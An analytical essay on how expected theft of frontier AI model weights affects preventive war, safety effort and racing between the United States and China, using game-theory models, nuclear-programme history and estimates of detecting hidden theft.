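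Fearon's essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* gives a reason to think these costs will stay high. It appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. A state cannot realistically test such a complicated attack. The defender can also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks, and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

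If Fearon is right, both motives for war are weak between the United States and China. The country behind in AI has less to fear because the leader cannot conquer it, and the leader has less to gain by attacking a country that steals its model weights. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using AGI to make weapons of mass destruction or to undermine societies from within.

But governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that the fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike was impossible. Brundage likewise warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to making its nuclear weapons useless. Their objection doesn't refute Fearon's technical argument, but it means that the argument can prevent an attack only if leaders in Washington and Beijing accept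 it.

A state might also choose an attack that brings smaller losses, such as a strike on a few data centres. If each side's losses in the worked example were halved, the threshold would fall from 0.19 to 0.095. The laggard would then attack even if theft capped the leader's chance of winning at 50%. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because a limited strike doesn't win the attacker everything at stake. Bas and Coe note that a limited attack would probably be less destructive than a war but might have to be repeated.

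### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest historical parallel to attacks on AI projects is attacks on nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied the attacks on nuclear programmes that governments carried out or considered from 1941 to 2000. They found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

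The United States and China meet some of these conditions. They have conflicting interests, and they fought each other in Korea, though that war ended more than 70 years ago. The main difference is that both have nuclear weapons. The best-known attacks, on Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, were on countries without them. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, but neither country attacked.

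The timing of some attacks fits Bas and Coe's model. Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor before it began operating and the Syrian one when it was close to completion. By waiting, Israel put off the losses an attack could bring without letting either country finish its reactor. But Iraq built a larger and more secret programme after the 1981 bombing, and historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one.

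A state that already has the weapon may also hold back from attacking a rival that might acquire it. According to Bas and Coe, who cite Fuhrmann and Kreps, once Israel had nuclear weapons, it did not seriously consider attacking Egypt's nuclear programme. But Egypt had little chance of success and soon gave up trying. Israel's situation was very different from that of a state facing a capable intelligence service that expects to steal a finished model.

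### What a leader could attack

A thief can copy weights in hours and keep further copies anywhere, so the owner cannot recover them. To stop a rival from using a stolen model, the leading state would have to destroy or disable the chips that could run it. If it acted before the theft, it would be attacking a rival for something the rival had not yet done, based on a guess about the rival's chances of success. Even after a theft, it might not know that one had happened.

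The chips would be hard to attack. The FAR.AI talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* contrasts nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, with AGI, which needs computing power, electricity and expertise. Those resources exist in dozens of facilities around the world. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so destroying all the chips available to a Chinese thief would mean bombing countries that had no part in the theft. The United States could cut off the rented chips much more easily by enforcing its licensing rules.

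Limiting chips could reduce the leader's motive for war but increase the laggard's. In the worked example, the leader attacks because theft would raise the laggard from 20% to 50%. If a chip shortage limited the laggard to 40%, *dq* − *p* would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, and the leader would hold back. But the same shortage would leave the leader at 60% instead of 50%. For a laggard worried about a leader rising from 30%, *dq* − *p* would increase from 0.15 to 0.24, which is enough to make the laggard attack.

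A leader in AI can also reduce the chance of theft by guarding its weights better. Bas and Coe's model leaves out this option because they assume that neither state can affect the chance that the technology spreads. A leader should prefer even very expensive security to a war with a nuclear power, unless it has come to believe that no security will work. The common assumption that a determined state will always get the weights could therefore be dangerous if a leader concluded from it that force was the only protection left.

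Copying also protects the leader's models. If a laggard bombed the data centre where the leader had trained a model, the leader could run a backup elsewhere. The laggard would have to attack before training finished, or destroy enough chips to stop the leader from using the model. Clark quotes RAND's suggestion that countries should spread their AI work among several hardened data centres, so that an attack on a few of them could not stop it. That would make an attack less attractive, but it might also give the leader more places to protect from spies.

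A thief that steals one model but cannot steal the next may have its own reason to attack, because its new strength will not last. Suppose that the theft makes the two states equal but the leader will be back at 80% in the next period. The leader is then rising from 50% to 80%, so *dq* − *p* is 0.22. That is above the threshold, so the thief attacks while it can. A theft that the leader could not prevent might therefore be less dangerous if the thief expected to repeat it. Better security introduced just after a theft could make an attack more likely, although the thief would need to have put its copy to military use very quickly.

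The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argued that large and rapid shifts in power usually result from a decision to arm. A state that expects arming to provoke an attack may therefore decide not to arm. The prospect of attack could also deter theft if the AI leader could detect the theft and credibly threaten to respond with force. However, a thief that expects to remain undetected has little reason to hold back.

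### Whether a leader can make its promises credible

The argument so far assumes that the stronger state will take whatever its strength allows. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could reassure its rivals by showing that it would not do so. The paper focuses on one extreme fear, which it calls "trampling": that a United States with a decisive strategic advantage would threaten another country's survival.

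They admit that a promise would be hard to believe if a rival was sure that America would get such an advantage and that America wanted to use it. But a rival might doubt that the advantage is possible, that America is on course to get it, or that America would use it to trample. If the rival gave each of these three conditions a 50% chance and treated them as independent, it would put the chance of trampling at one in eight. Halving its estimate of America's willingness to trample would reduce that to one in 16. America might only need to lower the rival's fear enough that war seems the worse choice.

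Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to make a country keep a promise today may look trivial once that country has overwhelming power. If an American president publicly promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, breaking the promise would damage America's reputation, but an aggressive government might accept that damage in exchange for dominance. Voters might not punish the government either, particularly if they thought the country had benefited.

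The type shift problem is that a government's intentions may change. A rival may trust the present American government and still worry about the next one, or worry that power will change the people who hold it. Better information would not remove this worry, because even a rival that knew today's intentions perfectly could not know how a future government will behave.

Some of their proposals, which they call foreclosure guarantees, try to remove the option of trampling, so that reassurance no longer depends on good intentions. Others include writing respect for sovereignty into the document that specifies how an AI should behave, using hardware to prevent certain capabilities, and changing who can authorise the use of powerful AI. They regard escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically as more speculative, partly because some of the technology does not exist. Delaney, in *Will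 competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, considers credible commitments perhaps the best way to reduce the risk of war over AI, though very hard to achieve. He suggests better lie detection, or an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others.

An AI that refuses would reassure a rival only if the rival could check that the owner had no other version, since the owner could use the weights to train the refusal away. A thief could do the same, so the leader might restrict itself to such a model and then face a stolen copy without the restrictions. This gives the leader a reason to secure the weights before making the commitment.

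Expected theft does help in another way, by making American restraint easier to trust. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may expect an American advantage to be temporary, in which case restraint need last only until they catch up. A rival that expects to steal the leading model within a year has to believe only that one government will keep its promise for that year, which is easier than believing that every later government will keep it too.

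This reassures only the laggard. To reassure a leader that fears losing its monopoly, the thief would have to promise not to exploit what it stole. Patell and Guest consider only American promises. The thief's promise would be at least as hard to believe, particularly if the thief denied the theft.

Other writers would rely less on promises. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war, including those MAIM relies on. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops AGI first. In the worked example, a stolen model would then raise the thief's chance of winning by less. If that chance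 stayed at 43% or below, the leader would have no reason to attack, even if it expected the theft to succeed. These preparations would reassure the thief's government only if they did not also make America better at attacking.

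## What hidden theft does to knowledge of a rival

In the bargaining examples, each state knew how strong its rival was and how strong it would become. Spying can bring real governments closer to that knowledge, which is why Habryka thought it could calm exaggerated fears. But secretly stealing a model also changes the thief's own strength, so the leader's estimate of the thief becomes less accurate even as the thief learns more about the leader.

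### What the thief learns

A government with a copied model can test it for as long as it likes on tasks it chooses, and so learn far more than it would from published scores. But the tests establish only a minimum for what the leader can do, because the leader may already have a better model or finish one next month. If AI is improving quickly, this information goes out of date as fast as the model does.

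Even a minimum would have been useful in some past races, when governments were alarmed by their own guesses about a rival. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that as early as 1959 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake with public boasts. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Yet the United States continued the programme that this fear had helped to start and built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after its government knew that it was ahead.

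Some statistical evidence suggests that spying calms rivals. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, compared data on reconnaissance satellites with data on militarized disputes from 1950 to 2010. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they conclude that satellites appear to have made the world more peaceful, because a state that is being watched finds it harder to launch a surprise attack. This only modestly supports the claim that theft is stabilizing, because theft gives a rival the weapon as well as information. A satellite can also warn of an army on the move, which a stolen model cannot.

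### What the victim can infer from silence

Suppose the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has stolen its newest model, and that its security staff would notice half of all thefts and never raise a false alarm. In 100 such cases, the rival steals the model 30 times and the staff notice 15 of the thefts. The leader hears no alarm in the other 85 cases, but the rival has stolen the model in 15 of them. Hearing no alarm therefore lowers the probability of theft only from 30% to about 18%.

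How reassuring silence is depends on the leader's starting estimate as well as on its chance of noticing a theft:

| Chance of theft before any evidence | After silence, if the leader notices half of thefts | After silence, if it notices 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 80% | 67% | 29% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% |

Some people start with an estimate near the bottom row of the table. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Gladstone AI, drawing on its interviews, claimed the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. Spies can penetrate a laboratory without copying its weights, but an official who treated the two as equivalent would learn very little from the absence of an alarm. The starting estimate is also the number with the least evidence to support it. Friedman observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgments in international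 politics tend to be the most subjective.

Doubt also accumulates as the leader releases more models. If it releases four, faces the same 30% risk with each and never hears an alarm, there is about a 54% chance that the rival has at least one of them, assuming the risks are independent. Even an alarm wouldn't prove theft if alarms are sometimes false. With a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has been stolen, an alarm about the first model would mean theft only about four times in five.

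### Planning for the worst

A planner still has to decide what to do about the remaining 18%. Suppose an unprepared leader would lose 100 if a rival had a stolen model. Better defences would halve that loss, but the leader would lose 5 by building them. Attacking the rival's data centres would mean losing 40 and, on a generous assumption, would remove the danger altogether.

| Response | Loss if there was no theft | Loss if there was | Average loss at 18% |
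|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 18 |
| Improve defences | 5 | 55 | 14 |
| Attack | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A planner who weighs the outcomes by their probability improves the defences unless the chance of theft is above 70%. A planner who looks only at the worst outcome attacks, even if the chance of theft is 1%, because the worst loss is 40 from attacking and 55 from improving the defences. But if better defences could cut the loss from theft to 30 instead of 50, both planners would choose them. Worst-case planning is therefore dangerous mainly when the available defences are poor.

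RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* recommends planning for the worst case, arguing that American governments foresaw many of the trends behind recent shocks but failed to plan for their most difficult forms. This is sensible advice, but it becomes dangerous if officials start to believe that the worst case is actually happening because they prepared for it.

Purely defensive preparations can alarm a rival. If the leader disconnects its command networks, moves its forces and puts its laboratories under guard, a rival that has stolen nothing may conclude that the leader has made a breakthrough or is getting ready to attack. If the rival had put the chance of an attack at 10%, and thought such measures 90% likely before an attack and 40% likely otherwise, it would raise its estimate to 20%. A rival that has stolen the model may conclude that the leader has found out, and hurry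 to use its copy before the leader acts.

Talking may not help much. The leader may not want to reveal what its security staff can detect, and its rival would deny the theft whether or not it was guilty. An innocent rival could hardly prove that it does not have the stolen weights, although a state that has a model can sometimes prove so by showing what the model does.

### Attacking on suspicion

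The threat of attack can deter a state from arming only if its rival would notice. Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that when the rival might not notice, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and finish before the rival can respond. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

To illustrate, if we use the losses in the table and leave out the option of better defences, the leader is willing to attack once the chance of theft reaches 40%. If it never attacked without an alarm, a laggard that found the gamble worthwhile would always steal. If the laggard always stole, the leader would always attack. Neither pattern can last, so each side has to act unpredictably. The laggard steals just often enough that, when no alarm has sounded, there is a 40% chance that it has the model. The leader sometimes attacks in these cases, and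 60% of those attacks hit a state that has stolen nothing.

This gets worse if the leader loses less by attacking. If it lost 10 instead of 40, it would be willing to attack at a 10% chance of theft, and nine out of ten attacks without an alarm would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against a state that was not arming.

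Better detection could end the guessing by making theft too risky to try, but the change itself might be dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) suggests that a sudden improvement in detection could make a state with a hidden weapons programme pause, retreat or rush to finish. A thief that expected to be exposed might similarly rush to use the stolen weights.

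Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. On their account, the United States attacked because it could not rule out a secret Iraqi weapons programme and thought a war would do much less harm than wrongly assuming there was no programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein had reason to leave some doubt, since a suspected arsenal could help deter Iran. A country that is behind in AI might also want its rival to believe it has a copy of the best model.

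The Iraq case is suggestive, but scholars still disagree about why the United States invaded, and some give more weight to the wish to remove Saddam than to uncertainty about his weapons. Iraq was also weak, whereas the likely losses from attacking a nuclear power could deter a government even when its suspicion is strong. Rendall and colleagues add that destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks could do it. The more realistic danger is that a government that has stolen nothing suffers a limited attack that seems to carry little risk, such as sabotage of a data centre.

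Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. *Peaceful Uncertainty* points out that most models of commitment problems assume that states know a shift in power is coming. In its model, states must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and they fight fewer wars. The earlier example shows why. In it, the leader attacked a laggard that was certain to rise from a 20% to a 50% chance of winning a war. If the theft behind that rise were only possible, and the laggard had just one chance at it, the leader would need to think it about 78% likely before attacking, so a suspicion of 18% would fall well short.

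### Whether it is safer to know that a race is close

Knowledge of a rival can be dangerous even when neither state is considering war, because it affects how carefully they develop the technology. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a randomly drawn capability *x*, between zero and a maximum. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which lowers its performance in the race to *x* − *s*. The winner deploys the technology and, with probability 1 − *s*, causes a disaster that harms both states equally. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at something in between, or at 0 if the two are bitter enemies.

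The better performer doesn't always win. A number *m*, which the paper calls decisiveness, sets how much an advantage counts:

chance that state 1 wins = 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × state 1's advantage in performance))

At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning the race. At *m* = 6, a state half a unit ahead wins about 95% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100%.

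Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases. In the "public" case, both states know both capabilities, perhaps because espionage has made secrecy impossible. In the "private" case, each knows only its own. In the third, neither knows even its own. They find the third case at least as safe as the private one, because a state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

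Public knowledge has opposite effects depending on the gap it reveals. States that discover a wide gap can relax, since the laggard has little hope and the leader has time to be careful, but states that discover a narrow gap cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, which makes public knowledge safer than private knowledge. The second can be stronger when a small advantage is decisive. In one of the paper's illustrations, the switch comes at *m* = 6.

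Suppose the states are bitter enemies, capability ranges from 0 to 3, and the better performer always wins, which is the extreme case. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is then about 15% if each state knows only its own capability and about 30% if each also knows its rival's.

Theft gives the laggard information and also narrows the gap that the information is about, a combination the model does not include. For example, if the same bitter enemies start with the leader 0.6 ahead, a theft might cut the gap to 0.2.

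| Situation | Leader's safety | Who wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| Hidden theft, leader suspects nothing | 0.6 | Thief | About 60% |
| Theft known to both | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |

If the theft is hidden, the leader remains as careful as its old lead allowed. The thief can also take some care, because it knows exactly how much it needs to beat the leader. Discovering the theft saves the leader from defeat but makes a disaster more likely. These differences would shrink if the technology were less decisive, and at *m* = 0 neither state would take any risk.

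There are two loose historical parallels. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy helped avoid a race because rivals did not know how far behind they were. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. Both cases fit the theory, but they do little to test it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

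*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which also models two competing states, suggests that uncertainty about who is ahead might make a moratorium on superintelligence stable in more circumstances. It leaves this idea to future work and doesn't include the uncertainty in its calculations.

### How much a government can see from outside

A leader that wants to know whether its rival has caught up can look for signs other than the theft itself, but Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that such signs are poor. He was criticizing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed MAIM as a way for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. For MAIM to work, each state must be able to see roughly how far the other has got.

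Arnold gives four reasons why it may not. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, architectures and use of data, as when DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence services can report it. Development is spread over many laboratories and sites. And there is "a fine line" between spying to monitor a rival and stealing secrets to overtake it, so checking can itself provoke the other side.

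He describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a final push towards superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might overlook a new architecture and respond too late.

Theft makes the second error more likely. A large training run needs a great many chips in one place for months, which a spy may notice, but a thief can skip the run. The number of chips a country owns is then a poor guide to how good its best model is, though it still limits how many copies the country can run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for and sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is high, but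 the paper also argues that a facility with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100s would be difficult to conceal. A planner who cannot rule out that a rival has stolen a model can therefore still estimate some limit on what the rival can do with it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to Arnold that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right about the source of the problem, but MAIM still depends on visibility because it requires states to act on what they see. They also expect an intelligence explosion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to notice. Theft would shorten that warning if the thief used the stolen model to start its own explosion.

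Work from 2026 suggests that governments remain badly informed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security, after a new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, appeared to match a leading American one at agentic work, meaning tasks a model carries out on its own over many steps. Such a result does not show whether the developer had better ideas, more chips than outsiders thought, a rival's outputs to imitate or a rival's weights. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that neither government has much incentive to disclose its progress or constraints, so the state of the competition usually stays hidden until an event exposes it.

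Public tests miss unreleased Chinese models as well as American ones. A security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says that China operates models that outsiders cannot examine, so the true gap between the two countries may be smaller or larger than it looks. The American government may not know what the best American models can do either. According to the America First Policy Institute, these models are available only to the staff of the companies that built them, which leaves a gap in the government's access and testing. Without that knowledge, officials cannot work out what a thief would have gained by taking one.

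*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for checking compliance with an agreement to limit AI research, including several for finding covert projects. Most of these methods are still proposals. Rivals could also check by agreeing to give each other access to their models. Finding a secret laboratory is also easier than finding a secret copy of a model, since a laboratory has staff, buildings and an electricity supply.

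### Who learns what

How much each side knows depends less on whether a theft has happened than on what the leader believes about it.

| | What the laggard knows | What the leader knows |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden theft | What the copied model can do, and that the leader overestimates its lead | Its own models, but it is wrong about its rival's |
| Suspected theft | Whether it stole the model, but not how the leader will respond | That its rival may be nearly equal or well behind |
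| Openly expected theft | That the leader plans for a close rival | That its lead may be no longer than the theft lag, but not whether a given theft has succeeded |

Hidden theft gives the thief the clearest view of its rival. It may also keep the peace for a while, because the leader doesn't know there is anything to react to. That peace may end in a confrontation, or when the leader discovers the theft.

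A leader that only suspects theft is in a harder position. It no longer trusts its lead, but it doesn't know where it now stands against its rival, and a rival that stole nothing suffers from this doubt as much as one that did. The mistaken wars that Debs and Monteiro describe can happen in this situation.

If both governments openly expect theft, a successful theft should surprise the leader less than if it had wrongly felt secure, because it already plans for a rival close behind. But the leader may then prepare for an equal that does not exist. Suppose it correctly estimates an 80% chance of theft and would detect only half of all thefts. If it detects none, it will still believe that its rival probably has the model, and it will be wrong one time in three. Expecting theft also gives the laggard some reassurance, as long as theft still seems possible. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a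 country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

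## How expected theft changes racing and safety effort

Even if rivals never attack each other, expected theft can change how much care they take in building AI. Theft shrinks the leader's lead, which leaves it less time for caution. But a laggard that expects to copy the winner has less to lose from coming second, so it puts less pressure on the leader. Game-theory models of technology races help show when each effect is stronger.

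### A smaller lead and a smaller prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race much like the one Emery-Xu and colleagues studied, in which the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is its safety level. Unlike in their model, luck plays no part, and the team with the highest capability minus *s* always wins. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team loses if a rival wins safely instead.

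Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *L*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *L* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore has no reason to compete as long as:

*s* − *L* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L*/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it sets its safety level *s* to its lead divided by the enmity (*L*/*e*), or to 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, *s* is 0.5. The laggard could win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would give it a lower expected payoff than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win.

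If theft halves the lead and changes nothing else, *s* falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If theft also halves enmity, because a loser can copy the winner's AI, *s* stays at 0.5. In general, theft makes the race more dangerous if it reduces the lead by a larger proportion than enmity, unless the lead is still larger than the enmity afterwards, in which case theft makes no difference.

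Thefts during the race shrink the lead, while enmity falls if the loser expects to steal the finished AI.

| Safety level of the leader | Loser could not copy the finished AI | Loser could copy it |
|---|---|---|
| No theft during the race | 0.5 | 1 |
| Theft during the race | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The most dangerous case is when a rival steals one model and strong security arrives afterward, as in the scenario from tlevin's thread, because the lead is then smaller but losing the race is still just as bad.

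Beliefs matter in this model even if they are wrong. A leader that expects a theft might cut its safety to 0.25, and would then run a 75% risk of disaster even if nobody stole anything. But a laggard that wrongly expects to copy the finished AI would put less pressure on the leader, which could then be more cautious. The calculation includes only the laggard's enmity, so its result doesn't change if theft makes the leader more hostile.

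Theft's effect on the lead is easier to estimate than its effect on enmity. On the earlier estimate, regular theft would cut China's average lag from nine months to five, a 44% reduction. If capability leads shrank in proportion, China's enmity would have to fall by the same percentage, from 0.6 to about 0.33, to leave safety unchanged. That is a lot to expect if the winner might do something irreversible before China could run a copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who count theft among several reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive, lower the expected benefit of racing only "modestly". In the model, a modest reduction in enmity would not make up for losing nearly half the lead.

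Theft could also bring more states into the race. Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams know each other's capabilities, adding a team always increases the danger, because the gap between the top two teams tends to shrink. If capabilities are random and range from zero up to the level of enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 75% with three.

### When catching up makes a laggard safer

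In that model, a narrow lead is always at least as dangerous as a wide one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that a close race is sometimes safer. In the draft's model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and each can deploy it at any time or wait to learn more. A more capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. Greater knowledge lets a state deploy the same capability more safely, and complete knowledge removes the risk.

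A state that is far behind may not compete if it has little chance of winning. If it has a real chance and would hate to lose, it may deploy the most capable system it can build before understanding that system well. Once it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable system with less risk. In one of the draft's illustrations, the chance that an attempt causes a disaster falls from 11% to 1%. But a state that minds losing less may not deploy anything until it has caught up, in which case catching up makes the race more dangerous.

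The effect of theft therefore depends on how far behind the laggard starts. A laggard with no chance of winning may be tempted to take risks if theft gives it a chance, while one that is desperate but already capable may become less willing to take them if theft brings it level with the leader.

An experiment gives some evidence that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. People playing a simplified game may behave differently from governments, and the result does not show how a leader would react to having its lead stolen.

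Applying the reassuring case to stolen weights is problematic because, in the draft's model, a state catches up by learning, and its new knowledge is what makes deployment safer. The model excludes the possibility that a state deploys a version more capable than its own knowledge allows. A thief could deploy such a version, since it gets the leader's capability without necessarily learning how to control it. Stealing weights might therefore let the laggard catch up without making it any safer.

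Stealing some of the leader's safety research might not solve the problem either. Stafford and colleagues found that a modest safety improvement can increase overall risk, because states become willing to deploy a powerful system they would otherwise have avoided. In one example with low enmity, states always deploy their most powerful system if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%, and hold back more as the chance rises above that. A thief that learned just enough to bring the risk below the threshold might therefore deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

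The draft also suggests that if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other, a state with a temporary advantage would have reason to take greater risks while the advantage lasted. This is close to the fifth step of the destabilizing case, in which a leader hurries before any theft has happened. However, the draft offers this idea as a subject for further study and does not derive it from the model.

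### Whether to speed up at all

These models assume that both sides are already racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when a country would choose to accelerate. Two equal countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability *x*, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

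A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but both countries must then bear *c*. It gains by accelerating if:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the rival accelerates, the country bears *c* whatever it does, so accelerating is always better. When the condition holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off holding back. When the left side is smaller than *c*, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

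Expected theft would raise *B*, because the loser could copy the winner's AGI. The table uses the illustrative values *A* = 10, *x* = 0.25 and *c* = 1. It shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it prefers to do the same. This confidence level is the left side of the condition divided by *c*.

| What the loser gets (*B*) | (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) | Confidence needed to hold back |
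|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 7 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 9 | 0.25 | 25% |

This supports the stabilizing case, since expected theft can turn an unavoidable race into one that a fairly small amount of trust could prevent. If copying the winner's AGI left the loser better off than the winner, perhaps because the loser avoided development costs, each country would prefer to wait for the other to build AGI first. Abraham and colleagues mention such a second-mover advantage as a possible extension of their model.

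But the countries in the model start out even, so neither has a lead to lose. The model therefore accounts for how theft shrinks the prize for winning, but not for how it shrinks the lead that a country could use for safety work. A higher *B* could persuade two equal countries to hold back, but theft could still leave a cautious leader with too little time to make its AI safe.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models two states that can each pause or race, and it accounts for both the gap between them and the winner's advantage. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly even, often the only stable outcome is that both race, because each might win by cutting corners. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause is worthwhile even if the states consider a catastrophe less harmful.

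A simplified calculation shows how much the winner's advantage can affect states' willingness to pause. It assumes that the two states are equal and that one that races while the other pauses is certain to finish first. If a safe loss is worth nothing, each state is willing to join a mutual pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If a safe loss is worth 30% of a safe win, the threshold falls to 1.3. Theft might raise the value of a safe loss in this way, but it would also push unequal states towards parity, where racing is most tempting.

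*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as starting in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. Adding cumulative risks, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation, could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on preventing the spread of AGI.

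On Root's argument, expected theft might instead encourage restraint by making countries fear the spread of AGI. In the RAND model, theft helps by making it less bad to lose the race, which requires that the loser can still steal. Countries that cooperate because they fear proliferation have a reason to stop theft, at least by third parties. This fear also gives them a reason to slow down only if doing so would reduce proliferation. If criminals would steal a dangerous model whether or not the two governments accelerated, the risk would give neither government a reason to slow down.

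### Companies, repeated theft and missing safeguards

Companies as well as governments decide how fast AI develops. The RAND model assumes that countries direct their companies, but companies also race for customers. In Gan's model of three laboratories, the contest for a commercial prize accounts for 65% of the catastrophe risk added by racing if development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% risk. Theft by a foreign government would do little to reduce this prize, because the thief would have trouble selling access to the stolen model.

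Even small commercial returns can prevent restraint in a repeated version of the RAND model, where countries earn something from AI each round until AGI arrives. In the example where the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 7, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round and each country sticks to one strategy until then, mutual restraint fails when accelerating earns a country as little as 0.03 more per round.

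In 2026, people in the industry cited rivals as a reason not to slow down alone. Gan cites writing from that year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and by the AI Futures Project for the objection that a laboratory that slows its research may lose commercial leadership. Gan's results give this objection some weight, because when one laboratory slows down, the others slow down by less. A rule that applied to every laboratory would avoid this problem, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed that September, does not limit how fast they develop AI. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties.

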